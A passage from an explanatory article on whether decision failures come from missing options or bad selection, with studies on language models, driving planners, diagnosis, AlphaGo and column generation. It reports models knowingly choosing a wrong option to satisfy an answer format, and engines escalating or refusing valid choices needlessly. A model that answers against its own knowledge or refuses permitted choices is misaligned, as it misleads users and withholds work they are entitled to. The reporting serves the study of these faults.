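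The researchers also tested whether the extra solutions were useful when circumstances changed. They took eight answers from a model, removed something from the task (such as one ingredient from a meal plan), and checked whether any of the answers still worked. Models trained with stored examples were more likely to have a valid alternative. This is close to what a safety reserve requires, because the alternative was already among the eight answers when the usual one failed.

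The method can keep only solutions the model has found at least once, and it needs a program that can check whether a solution is correct and distinguish between kinds of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues also warn that a solution can pass the check and still be risky or costly.

Keeping a model close to its starting point is a simpler way to preserve variety. In their tests this usually lowered accuracy, but it worked better than stored examples on two kinds of problem where the starting model was already varied. Zhou and Li instead blended some layers of their late Countdown model with the version from step 50. The blend found 37% more of the valid solutions and was just as accurate on single answers. Developers who keep earlier versions of a model may be able to recover some of what later training removed.

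### Other models and later attempts

Training can narrow two models towards different answers. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, the combined answers of two independent models included more kinds of correct solution than either model produced alone. The same program checked whether these answers were correct.

Suppose one model gives the acceptable option once in a thousand draws and another gives it once in twenty. Twenty draws from the first have a 2% chance of including it, and twenty from the second have a 64% chance. A developer often does not know in advance which model is better, and can protect against choosing the wrong one by taking ten draws from each, which gives a 41% chance. Splitting the draws helps less if both models learned from similar data and omit the same options.

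Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, is a weaker substitute. It exposed more solutions in some of d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests, though sometimes with lower accuracy. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as its base model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

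Search can also use what earlier attempts revealed, as Tomihari and Ichikawa's system does with its rounds of criticism. The programs it recovered were correct by the task's own standard as well as different. More independent attempts may not be enough, as in the film question that Zhai and colleagues use. An agent allowed only one search cannot look up the director's nationality, because it does not yet know who the director is. Repeating that first search a thousand times would return the same page, but a second search that uses the first result can reach the answer.

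## How often a missing option, rather than a bad choice, is to blame

Widening a candidate set is worth doing only if missing options are causing the failures. Researchers can check this by replacing the selector with an oracle, an imaginary selector that always picks the best candidate. They save every candidate the system produced, judge them all afterwards, and count a decision as a success if at least one was acceptable. Decisions that still fail are coverage failures, and those where only the real selector failed are selection failures.

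If A is the share of decisions the system gets right and C is its coverage, the failures divide as follows:

1 − A = (1 − C) + (C − A)

The first term on the right is the share of decisions lost to omission, and the second is the share lost to selection. In the software-engineering tests described earlier, GPT-5.4 nano lost 21.0 percentage points to omission and 2.6 to selection, so missing options caused 89% of its failures.

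The test needs a reliable judge of what is acceptable. A lenient judge makes omissions look like selection failures, and this becomes more likely as the set grows. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates. It will accept at least one option in about 8% of sets of eight bad candidates, and in 63% of sets of 100. A judge that is too strict reports omissions where a good option was available.

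The split also depends on N, the number of candidates. With one candidate there is nothing to select, so every failure is a coverage failure. With more candidates, some of these become selection failures, even if the system's accuracy stays the same. In Brown and colleagues' maths tests, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 barely improved any selector. For the selector that improved most, the share of failures that were coverage failures fell from 29% to 3%. A claim that most of a system's failures are coverage failures therefore means little without the number of candidates and the selector.

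### Predicting opinions

Zhao and colleagues' stance task shows how much the split can change when N stays fixed. A model reads a Hacker News user's earlier comments and predicts which of about six listed positions that user took in a new discussion. The table gives results for Gemini 3.7 Flash on 781 test cases, with the last column calculated from the formula above.

| Method | Candidates | Coverage | Right pick when covered | Accuracy | Failures due to omission |
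| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single answer | 1 | 27.5% | 100% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Consensus | 4 | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% | 91% |
| Verbalized sampling | 4 | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% | 36% |

In the consensus method, the model answers four times and then picks the answer that best reflects their agreement. The four answers usually repeat one position, so the right position is often missing. Verbalized sampling, which asks for several answers with probabilities in one request, produced nearly four different positions per case. That more than doubled coverage, but accuracy fell slightly. On the same task with the same model, the main fault was omission with the consensus method and selection with verbalized sampling.

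The 73.2% is only slightly better than chance, since four different positions picked at random from six would include the right one about two thirds of the time. Picking at random from four would then be right 25% of the time, not much below the 34.8% the model achieved. When a task has few possible answers, a system can reach high coverage largely by guessing.

Zhao and colleagues also had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, score every listed position so that the right one was never missing, but this hardly improved accuracy. The model was correct in 25.9% of cases, compared with 26.9% when it just gave one answer. Adding a separate score for how well the user's past comments supported each position raised accuracy to 28.0%.

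A better selector might not recover all the selection failures. The oracle uses what the person went on to write, while a real selector has only their history, which may not be enough to identify the right option. Some reference answers could also be wrong, since GPT-5.5 assigned them from the users' comments.

### Finding the right place to click

In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the oracle test on models that operate computer screens. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and gives the coordinates of a point to click. The answer is correct if the point lies inside the intended button, icon or piece of text, so a program can check it exactly.

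Across four models, an oracle choosing from eight random samples was 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points more accurate than the model's single most likely answer, averaged over five benchmarks. A geometric selector, which picks the sampled point with the smallest total distance to the others, changed accuracy by −1.4 to +0.3 points. The samples often contained a correct click, but this selector captured almost none of the gain.

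The geometric selector relies on the right answer being where most of the samples are. In the cases that the oracle rescued, the correct point often appeared only once or twice among the eight samples, so the selector usually chose from a larger cluster of wrong points. When most samples are correct, the model's single answer is usually correct too, so selection can improve little. A selector trained to recognize the right element might do better, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

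Omission still seems to account for most of the errors on this task. When limited to a single answer, Qwen3.5-4B, one of the four models, was wrong on about 37% of the items in the full benchmarks. If the smaller samples used for the oracle test were similar, even an 11-point gain would leave roughly 70% of those errors, with no correct point among the eight. Many of the missed targets were tiny. Cropping the screenshot around the target corrected 24.1% of the errors and spoiled only 1.3% of the correct answers, but the researchers used the target's known location to place the crop, and a working system would have to find the right region first. For these omissions, a clearer view of the screen may help more than further samples.

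Both sets of results are evidence that omission is not always the main fault. On the stance task, most of verbalized sampling's failures were selection failures, and on the screen task, the selector captured almost none of the potential gain from the extra samples.

### Driving

Driving planners are a useful safety case because researchers can simulate every candidate trajectory, a short series of future positions for the car that typically covers about four seconds. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes one common design, in which the planner scores every trajectory on a fixed list in each new scene and follows the highest-scoring one. Other planners generate a new set of trajectories for each scene.

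*DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the oracle test to six planners on 12,146 recorded scenes. A simulator runs each trajectory among the recorded traffic and scores it from 0 to 100. The score is an average of progress, time to collision and comfort, multiplied by marks for avoiding at-fault collisions and for staying on the drivable area. A trajectory that fails completely on either of those two marks scores zero.

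| Planner | Trajectory chosen | Best of 64 | Best in full set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZTRS | 87.13 | 93.87 | 99.88 |
| GTRS | 90.93 | 96.42 | 99.88 |
| Hydra-MDP | 90.83 | 96.67 | 99.88 |
| iPad | 91.79 | 98.57 | 98.57 |
| RAP-DINO | 93.82 | 98.31 | 98.31 |
| DrivoR | 94.54 | 99.45 | 99.45 |

The first three planners share a fixed list of 16,384 trajectories, and the other three generate 64 per scene. For all six planners, the best trajectory in the set was, on average, much better than the one the planner chose. With the fixed list, missing trajectories account for only 0.12 points of the shortfall from a perfect score.

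The middle column shows how a filter can create omissions. Rao and colleagues cut the long list to the 64 trajectories that the planner itself rated highest, then let a second scoring model choose among them. The cut lowered the best available score by between 3.2 and 6.0 points. Even a perfect selector working from ZTRS's shortlist would score 93.87, lower than DrivoR's actual result.

Average scores can hide rare disasters, so the scenes where a planner chose a zero-scoring trajectory matter more for safety. A second study by the same team, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives enough information to put a limit on omission there. The best of one planner's 64 trajectories averaged 99.78, so at most about 0.22% of scenes could have had nothing better than zero. The planner chose a zero-scoring trajectory in 1.65% of scenes. In at least 86% of those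 scenes, then, it had a trajectory that scored above zero and picked one that didn't. (A score above zero doesn't guarantee a good trajectory, only that it avoided complete failure on collisions and road boundaries.)

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, put more of the blame on the candidate trajectories. They argue that a planner with only weak candidates will return a weak trajectory, however good its scorer. Their method uses a scoring model to search for new trajectories near the planner's own choice, and it improved all the planners they tested. They also cite research in which an ideal selector does better than the human driver, and they take this as a sign that the candidate set is often the limit. That result seems to suggest the opposite, since an ideal selector can beat the human only if the set already contains better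 trajectories.

The gains from search are harder to attribute to other causes, but much of the improvement may come from a better scorer. Rao and colleagues separated the two effects. When the new scorer chose among ZTRS's existing 64 trajectories, the score rose from 87.13 to 90.56. Searching for new trajectories with their method added another 0.46 points. Three of the other four planners in this comparison also gained more from the new scorer, and only RAP-DINO gained more from the search.

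Xu and colleagues may be closer to the truth for unfamiliar scenes. On a harder benchmark that includes artificially altered situations, Rao and colleagues' search beat rescoring by 2.41 points for Hydra-MDP, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 4.54. For DrivoR the gain was 1.66 points, but the interval included zero. Acceptable trajectories can also be very close to unacceptable ones. In one scene where the car had to stop, the high-scoring endpoints lay in a strip 0.30 metres wide, and shifting the requested endpoint sideways by 0.05 metres changed the score from 100 to 0. A coarse list of trajectories could easily miss that strip.

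Rao and colleagues found that adding trajectories without improving the scorer led to worse picks. When they added 960 candidates to each set of 64, the best available score rose by 0.22 to 1.47 points, but the score of the trajectory that a single scoring model picked fell by 1.49 to 1.89 points. Requiring a second scoring model to agree recovered roughly that loss. Best-of-N selection has the same problem when scores are imperfect, but here a bad pick can cause a crash.

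All these figures depend on the simulator's scoring. The recorded traffic does not react to the car, so a trajectory that would force another driver to brake may get the wrong score. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) shows six selected scenes in which a planner's wavering path scores higher than the human driver's path and passes the checks for collisions, road boundaries and comfort. The human driver averages only 94.8 on the main benchmark. A near-perfect oracle score therefore means that the set contains a trajectory the simulator rates highly, but not necessarily one that a careful driver would accept.

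Comparison with an oracle can also make selection look worse than it is. In *Improving While Deployed* (2026), learned scorers chose from 133 trajectories and picked the one closest to an expert's path only about 12% of the time. Picking the second closest counts as a miss, even if the two differ by only a few centimetres. Five of the candidates were slightly altered copies of the expert's path, which gave the oracle options that a working planner would not have.

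### Medical diagnosis

Some studies of diagnostic error record a failure to think of the right disease separately from other mistakes. In *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, 33 doctors early in their training each described one of their own errors, mostly from the emergency department. They then marked which items on a standard list of diagnostic steps had contributed to the error. Failing to consider the right diagnosis, or considering it too late, was the most common answer, at 78.1%.

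That figure includes errors that omission only partly caused. The doctors could mark several steps, and 77.4% also said they had taken an inaccurate history or misinterpreted it, while 61.3% said they had given the wrong weight to physical examination findings. One fault can lead to another, since a doctor who misunderstands the patient's history may never have a reason to think of the right disease. The category also includes diseases the doctors considered late, as well as those they never considered.

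Hindsight may also inflate the figure. According to *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, most knowledge of diagnostic error comes from retrospective and observational studies, which are prone to hindsight bias. Once doctors know that the patient had a blood clot in the lung, they can easily conclude that they should have thought of it.

Computer-generated lists can be checked more objectively, though they are not the doctor's own list of possible diagnoses. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* reviewed past cases in which software took the patient's medical history and suggested possible diseases. The software had listed the correct disease in 5 of the 16 cases with a diagnostic error (31%) and in 64 of the 122 cases without one (52.5%). This fits the idea that a missing suggestion contributes to errors, but with only 16 errors the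 difference could be due to chance.

The doctors could consider diseases that were not on the software's list. They avoided error in 58 cases where the correct disease was missing from the list, and made an error in five cases where it was present. All 16 missed diseases were common conditions, such as pneumonia and heart failure, and 15 had typical symptoms. Problems with ordering further tests contributed to 13 of the errors, so in some cases the doctor may have thought of the right disease but not followed it up.

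To measure properly how often diagnostic errors come from a missing option rather than a bad choice, researchers would need doctors to write down every disease they were considering before anyone knew the correct diagnosis. Without those records, the evidence suggests that failure to consider the right disease is common in diagnostic errors, but it doesn't show how often that failure is the decisive cause.

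### AlphaGo's fourth game

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Its only loss shows how omission and misjudgement can follow each other. AlphaGo's policy network gave each possible move a probability, which directed the search towards promising moves. A separate value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

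AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game until Lee's 78th move, an unexpected wedge in the centre of the board. According to a participant in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis said in an interview that AlphaGo had put the chance of this move below 1 in 10,000. The participant reasons that AlphaGo's search would have spent little time on the move before Lee played it. The account is second-hand, but it describes a clear case of a system leaving out an important possibility. The missing option was an opponent's move, so the case is closer to Yudkowsky's example of failing to predict what an optimizer will do than to a planner missing one of its own actions.

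The omission helps to explain why the move was a surprise, but not the whole loss. AlphaGo could analyse the move directly once it was played, but it still misjudged the position for several moves. Hassabis placed the program's mistake at move 79, its reply. In posts that *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces, he wrote that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at that point, and that the estimate fell sharply only at move 87.

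AlphaGo may well have had a good reply to Lee's move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, keeps a comfortable lead after that move. The public accounts do not show whether AlphaGo examined such a reply at move 79 and rated it too low, or never examined it seriously, so the mistake could have been either a bad choice or a missing option.

beSUCCESS quotes David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, as saying after the game that internal evaluations alone make it hard to find weaknesses. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, which gives a possible reason. If the program almost never proposes a move for either side, games against itself will rarely test how well it responds to that move.

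## What a selector does when no candidate is acceptable

A ranking always has a top item, so a selector that only compares candidates will return one even when all of them are harmful, and the result will look normal.

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant ask a planning system how to repair a leaking tank. The system proposes five plans and estimates the chance that each would seriously injure a worker, at 9%, 12%, 18%, 22% and 30%. The 9% plan ranks first. It would also rank first if every estimate were a tenth as large, and it might then be acceptable. The operators therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether the top plan is acceptable.

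An absolute threshold can show that no candidate is acceptable. If a plant allows no plan with more than a 1% chance of serious injury, and all five candidates exceed that limit, the system reports that it has no acceptable plan. The operators then know they need another plan, although the threshold doesn't identify what it is (perhaps draining the tank first).

A selector can rank plans correctly as long as the scoring model's risk estimates are in the right order. To reject bad plans with a threshold, it needs the estimates themselves to be roughly accurate, because a plan with a 9% risk can pass if the model puts it at 0.8%. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although statistical rules can help set the cutoff from past cases.

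### Confidence that depends on the competition

Many selectors report a probability for each option, which looks like the absolute measure that a threshold needs. Often it is only a share of a fixed total. A common formula turns scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of option i = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax shares unchanged. Scores of 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give the first option a share of 56%, and so do scores of −8, −9, −10, −10 and −10. A high share can therefore mean that an option is good, or only that the others are worse.

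In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three decision models, TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Decision models give each option on a supplied list a probability instead of writing text. When the lists contained no correct option, Jev and d1 still picked one every time. Their average confidence in these wrong picks ranged from 49% to 87%, depending on the model and the type of question.

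Asking about each option separately removes the competition between them but introduces other errors. One of Munot's questions is which of two tennis players is older, and two of the ten listed passages give the birth dates needed to answer it. When asked whether each passage supported the answer, Jev gave one a 31% probability and the other 14%. A 50% threshold would wrongly reject both and produce an empty set. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the best threshold on these separate answers identified the full set of correct options less often than the best threshold on the shares did.

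### Questions with no right answer

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave language models multiple-choice questions in which both options were wrong. The questions included simple addition problems, 400 questions on academic and professional subjects, and 200 medical questions. The standard prompt told the model to respond only with A or B. Some versions added a warning that the answer might not be among the options, and others ordered the model to choose one anyway. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the right answer itself.

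The researchers ran these tests in August and September 2024. GPT-4o got every addition right when the correct sum was one of the two options. When neither option was correct, it passed 0.9% of the time with the warning and never without it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 99% of the time with the warning and 0.1% without. The largest Llama 3.1 model did better, passing 100% of the time with the warning and 42.5% without. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku did about as badly on the medical questions as on the additions, so higher stakes did not seem to improve their results.

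Further training often made the problem worse. Without a warning, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B passed on 99% of the additions, while the version trained to follow instructions and please users passed on 16%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figure fell from 80% to 39%. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, but a later round of reinforcement learning raised it to 100%.

Góral and colleagues see a conflict between helpfulness and critical judgement, but the base models may have succeeded simply because they had not learned to obey the rule about answering only A or B. In a separate test, removing that rule raised the pass rate without a warning from 9% to 84%. Some models worked out the correct answer and still followed the required format. Asked to work out 59 + 63 step by step, Claude 3 Haiku correctly reached 122 and then chose 123. Many selectors have interfaces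 that likewise require them to return one of the candidates.

Models rejected both options far more often when the options were obviously dangerous. One of 50 such questions asked how to use household bleach and offered a choice between leaving the container open indoors and mixing the bleach with ammonia. GPT-4o refused both options on 88% of these questions when the prompt gave no warning, and on 68% when the prompt ordered it to choose. These results are only partly reassuring, because the harm in a database migration or a network command is seldom so easy to see.

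People make the same mistake. Of 50 volunteers who did 30 additions, three of which had no correct option, 14 missed all three, even though they could type any answer they liked. (The paper's other figures for this group don't quite add up, so the exact share is uncertain.)

Newer models do better but still fail. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 maths questions, leaving nine wrong ones, and told the models to abstain if none of the choices was correct. Gemini 3.0 Flash still picked a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, GPT-5 11.6%, Claude Sonnet 5 20.7% and the small GPT-4.1 nano 52.2%. For the stronger models, little of this comes from not knowing the answer. On questions that each had solved in all three earlier runs with the correct answer present, GPT-5 picked a wrong answer 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%.

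The prompt also stated a scoring rule: 4 points for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of c points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, an answer with probability p of being correct is worth giving only if

4p > c(1 − p), or p > c/(4 + c)

Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points moves this cutoff from 11% to 33%, so a model that accounts for its chance of being wrong should abstain more often. But on questions it could solve, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong answer about 13% of the time at every penalty. Either it did not account for that chance, or its confidence in the wrong answer was above the cutoff each time.

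The prompt's wording mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate on questions it could solve rose from 9.1% to 31.2% when the prompt gave the scoring rule but did not mention that every choice might be wrong. Telling the model to abstain if unsure was no better, with an error rate of 32.5%, perhaps because it was not uncertain about its answers.

These rates may be somewhat too high for maths. Kim and Jung ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, and some of the remaining options may have been correct. They had already excluded 119 questions for faults of this kind, including one where the answer 1:4 had been removed but the equivalent 15:60 remained. Other subjects may be harder. GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option on 46.5% of 340 questions from many fields, compared with 14.4% in maths, although the two sets also differed in the number of options.

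Adding "none of the above" to the list helps most when the other options are obviously irrelevant. Munot's three models chose it for 93% to 100% of lists that contained only random, unrelated options. They chose it for only 7% to 37% of legal cases in which the state had violated none of the ten listed articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. A set of plans without a safe one probably resembles the legal cases more, since every plan is a relevant attempt at the task.

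### Contracts and routes

Li and colleagues tested Jev and several language models on two artificial network-control tasks. In the first, the system had to read a request and pick the matching service contract from a catalogue, or ask for new candidates if none matched. In the second, it was given eight routes and had to pick the cheapest one that met a requirement, such as passing through certain points in order, avoiding others, or staying within a budget or a maximum number of hops. If no route met the requirement, it had to escalate by asking for a new list.

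| Engine | No matching contract: asked for new candidates | No feasible route: escalated | Feasible route listed: picked the right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 45 of 48 | 4 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 of 48 | 67 of 120 | 78 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14 of 48 | 49 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 16 of 48 | 109 of 120 | 9 of 120 |

Jev detected nearly every missing contract but almost never detected a missing feasible route. DeepSeek's model detected very few missing contracts but just over half of the lists without a feasible route. Jev usually picked the right route when the list contained it, so a general weakness at routes doesn't explain its misses.

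An engine can detect a missing contract by comparing the request with each description and finding that none fits. Detecting that no route is feasible takes more work, because an infeasible route can look much like a feasible one. The engine has to follow each of the eight routes link by link, count the hops, add up the cost and check the order of the points before it can conclude that none will do. A rough sense of which route is better may be enough to choose well when the list contains a good route, but not to show that it contains none.

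In the same tests, a simple program that checked only whether each route was connected caught all 20 cases with a disconnected route and none of the 100 with other problems. A program that checked every requirement caught all 120, in less than a millisecond.

A selector can do well on lists with no acceptable candidate by escalating too readily. GLM-4.7-Flash caught 109 of 120 such lists but picked the right route in only 9 of the 120 cases where one was available. The published counts do not show how many of its 111 errors were needless escalations, but a selector that always escalated would handle all 120 lists of the first kind correctly and none of the second. Designers therefore need to test the two situations separately.

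An overall accuracy figure can hide either fault. If 5% of route requests had no feasible route on the list, Jev's results imply that it would be right about 75% of the time overall but miss 97% of the requests with no feasible route.

Li and colleagues recommend naming the component that owns the coverage check, meaning the one responsible for detecting that no candidate will do. In their examples, this would be the catalogue service or the program that computes routes, and it would report "no feasible candidate" as an explicit result that the controller has to handle. Without a named owner, the engine's designers may assume that the controller does the checking while the controller's designers assume that the engine does. (As noted earlier, their counts cannot show how common this is.)

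Jev was responsible for the check in both tasks and failed in one, so assigning responsibility for the check doesn't ensure that it works. Ordinary code is better suited to the check when the requirements are precise, as they are for routes. If the request is vague, someone first has to turn it into requirements that a program can test.

### What makes a fallback safe

A system that finds no acceptable candidate still has to do something. Designers often include fallback options that are always in the set, such as refusing, asking a person, stopping or handing control to a simpler system. A fallback guarantees coverage only if, when it is needed, the system can still carry it out and doing so leads to a safe result from the current state.

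Braking shows how quickly a fallback can stop meeting these conditions. A car needs this distance to stop:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a after a delay t needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. At 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 15 + 75 = 90 metres. If an obstacle is 100 metres ahead, the planner can spend another third of a second looking for a better plan. After that, stopping is still on its list of candidates but no longer prevents the crash.

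Stopping in time can be dangerous too. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane or on a level crossing has only exchanged one risk for another. A pump that delivers a drug to maintain a patient's blood pressure cannot safely switch itself off when it detects a fault, and a surgeon cannot safely stop halfway through an operation.

Asking for help is safe only if help arrives in time and can solve the problem. In Li and colleagues' route task, escalating loaded routes that the researchers had prepared and checked in advance, so a justified request always led to a usable route. A working controller would have to find new routes, and there might not be any. Li and colleagues treat recovery after a correct escalation as a separate problem that still needs evaluation.

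The Simplex architecture, an approach from control engineering, builds the two conditions into the design. An advanced controller, which may be too complex to verify, normally runs the system, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified stands by. The engineers work out the set R of all states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A monitor then applies one rule:

allow an action only if every state it could lead to is in R

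If the system starts in R, this rule keeps it there, so the simple controller can still take over safely when the advanced controller has no action that passes. The monitor has to intervene before the system leaves R, which can be well before any visible harm. The car in the example is already too close to brake in time when it is 80 metres from the obstacle.

Shielding applies a similar idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Before the agent acts, a program called a shield uses a model of the environment to work out which actions could lead to breaking a safety rule. The shield either removes those actions from the agent's choices or replaces one if the agent picks it. A well-designed shield also prevents later coverage failures by blocking actions that do no immediate harm but lead to a state with no safe action left.

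Both methods depend on an accurate model. If engineers calculated R for dry roads, the car may leave R on an icy road without the monitor detecting it. Both also need a precise definition of safety, which is easier to write for the distance between two cars than for medical advice.

### When to fall back

Sometimes the fallback is worse than the candidates. If the chemical tank leaks slowly, the operators can close off the area and wait for an engineer. But if waiting has a 40% chance of seriously injuring someone nearby, the 9% plan is better, even though its risk is far above the plant's limit. The system therefore needs both a threshold and a ranking. The operators can use the threshold to see that they have no acceptable option and should keep looking, and the ranking to find the least harmful thing to do in the meantime.

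The right threshold therefore depends on what the fallback costs. Suppose the best candidate has a probability p of causing a loss L, and falling back costs F, including the value of the work left undone. Falling back is better when

p·L > F, or p > F/L

If an accident would cost £1 million and a safe stop costs £5,000, the system should stop whenever the risk is above 0.5%. If stopping in traffic is expected to cost £200,000, the cutoff rises to 20%.

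A system that falls back too often becomes much less useful, and people may start to ignore its warnings. Suppose 2% of decisions have no acceptable candidate, and the selector falls back on 95% of those but also on 10% of the others. In 1,000 decisions, it would fall back 19 times when it should and 98 times when it shouldn't, so about five in six fallbacks would be unnecessary. Munot found that a real system, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, refused nearly half of the lists of unrelated options, which is mostly reasonable, but also needlessly refused 5% of the lists in which every option was a copy of the same correct answer.

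Another of Li and colleagues' tasks suggests how much an unnecessary fallback can reduce the number of correct decisions. The engines assigned work to servers and could ask for fresh data instead of choosing. When the controller took over checking the data and removed that option, GLM-4.7-Flash's correct decisions rose from 1 to 71 out of 120, and Jev's rose from 29 to 84. The instructions changed at the same time, so removing needless requests for data may explain only part of the gain.

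Frequent fallback can also delay help for urgent cases. An operator who spends three minutes on each request can handle 20 an hour. If a fleet of vehicles makes 1,000 decisions an hour and asks for help with 3% of them, the operator receives 30 requests an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour and urgent requests wait with the rest. Li and colleagues measured the same effect with automated decisions that took half a second each. All 300 requests met a ten-second deadline when they arrived one at a time, but none did when about five arrived every second and had to queue.

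## Column generation: calculating what a missing option could be worth

A threshold can show that none of the candidates is acceptable, but not whether a better option exists outside the set. For some problems a program can calculate whether one does, even when there are far too many possible options to list. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and logistics, do this with a method called column generation when they plan delivery routes, work shifts and the cutting of raw materials. The method is named after the columns in the table of numbers that describes such a problem, where each column is one option.

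*Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (Dantzig and Wolfe, 1960) described the idea as a way to plan for a firm with several parts. A coordinator combines proposals from each part's manager into the best overall plan, which also gives prices for whatever the parts share. Each manager then proposes the plan that is best for their own part at those prices. The coordinator finds the best mix of old and new proposals, which gives new prices, and the managers propose again. The process ends after a finite number of rounds, and the coordinator never needs a list of everything the parts could do.

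Gilmore and Gomory (1961), in *A Linear Programming Approach to the Cutting-Stock Problem*, applied the same idea to a factory that cuts long pieces of material into the lengths that customers have ordered. Each way of cutting up one piece is a pattern, and the number of patterns can be enormous. Their method creates a useful pattern by solving a smaller problem, instead of looking through a list of patterns to find one.

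### The loop

Kuroiwa and Lam (2026), in *Column Generation with Domain-Independent Dynamic Programming*, set out the modern form. Each option j costs cⱼ and supplies aᵢⱼ units of requirement i, and the plan needs at least bᵢ units of each requirement. The full problem is to choose how much of each option to use, λⱼ ≥ 0, so as to

minimize Σⱼ cⱼλⱼ, subject to Σⱼ aᵢⱼλⱼ ≥ bᵢ for every i

The solver works on it in four steps:

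1. Solve the restricted master problem, which is the same problem with only the options generated so far.
2. Read off the dual price πᵢ of each requirement, which is the amount the total cost would rise if the plan needed one more unit.
3. Solve the pricing problem. Among all possible options, find the one with the lowest reduced cost, cⱼ − Σᵢ πᵢaᵢⱼ.
4. If that reduced cost is negative, add the option and return to the first step. Otherwise, stop.

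The reduced cost is an option's cost minus the value, at current prices, of what it supplies. If it is negative, the option supplies those things more cheaply than the current plan does, so adding it could help.

When no option has a negative reduced cost, no plan can cost less than the current one, even a plan that uses options the solver never generated. Every option then costs at least as much as the things it supplies are worth, and any plan that meets the requirements supplies things worth at least Σᵢ πᵢbᵢ, which equals the cost of the current plan.

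### A worked example

Suppose a factory must cut 30 pieces of length 3 and 20 pieces of length 4 from as few rolls of length 10 as possible. For now, it may use fractions of a roll. The pattern (2,1) cuts two pieces of length 3 and one of length 4 from a roll.

The factory starts with only two patterns, (3,0) and (0,2). It needs 10 rolls of each, or 20 in total. One more piece of length 3 would take a third of a roll and one more piece of length 4 would take half a roll, so the dual prices are 1/3 and 1/2.

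The table shows what each pattern is worth at these prices and at the later ones. Any other pattern is one of these with some pieces left out.

| Pattern | Length used | Worth at prices 1/3 and 1/2 | Worth at prices 1/4 and 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3,0) | 9 | 1 | 3/4 |
| (2,1) | 10 | 7/6 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 7 | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| (0,2) | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The pricing problem finds (2,1). A roll costs 1 and this pattern yields pieces worth 7/6, so its reduced cost is −1/6.

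Before adding the pattern, the factory can already limit what all the missing patterns together could save. No pattern is worth more than 7/6, so if the factory divides both prices by 7/6, no pattern is worth more than 1. At the lower prices, 2/7 and 3/7, the whole order is worth 30 × 2/7 + 20 × 3/7, or about 17.14. Each roll supplies at most 1 of that, so every possible plan needs at least 17.14 rolls. When every option costs 1 and the best is worth at least 1, the general rule is

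lowest possible cost ≥ current cost / highest worth of any option

which here is 20 ÷ (7/6). Ataei (2026), in *Entropic Column Generation and Lehmer Branch-and-Price for Bin Packing Problem*, gives a short proof of this rule, known as Farley's bound. Missing patterns can therefore save the factory at most 2.86 of its 20 rolls.

With (2,1) added, the best plan uses it for 15 rolls and (0,2) for 2.5, for a total of 17.5 rolls. The new prices are 1/4 and 1/2. No pattern is now worth more than 1, so the loop stops.

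If the factory can only use whole rolls, it needs at least 18. Fifteen rolls cut as (2,1) and three as (0,2) are enough, with one piece of length 4 to spare. The earlier bound of 17.14 also rounds up to 18, so the factory could have proved this plan optimal without solving the second pricing problem. *Advancing Branch-and-Price for Graph Coloring* (2026) uses the same bound to stop generating options once further rounds cannot raise the rounded-up figure.

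The loop can also start from a set of patterns that doesn't meet the requirements, which is the situation closest to a coverage failure. Suppose the set contains only the pattern (3,0), which makes no pieces of length 4. The solver adds an imaginary supplier who sells those pieces for 100 rolls each. The dual price of length 4 becomes 100, and the pricing problem finds (0,2), worth 200. If the loop ends with the imaginary supplier still in use, and its price is high enough, no combination of patterns can fill the order. The solver can therefore distinguish a requirement that the current options fail to meet from one that no option can meet.

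### Why a search that finds nothing proves nothing

To check that one option would help, you only have to multiply by the prices and compare the result with the cost. Showing that no option would help is much harder, because the claim also covers options nobody has looked at.

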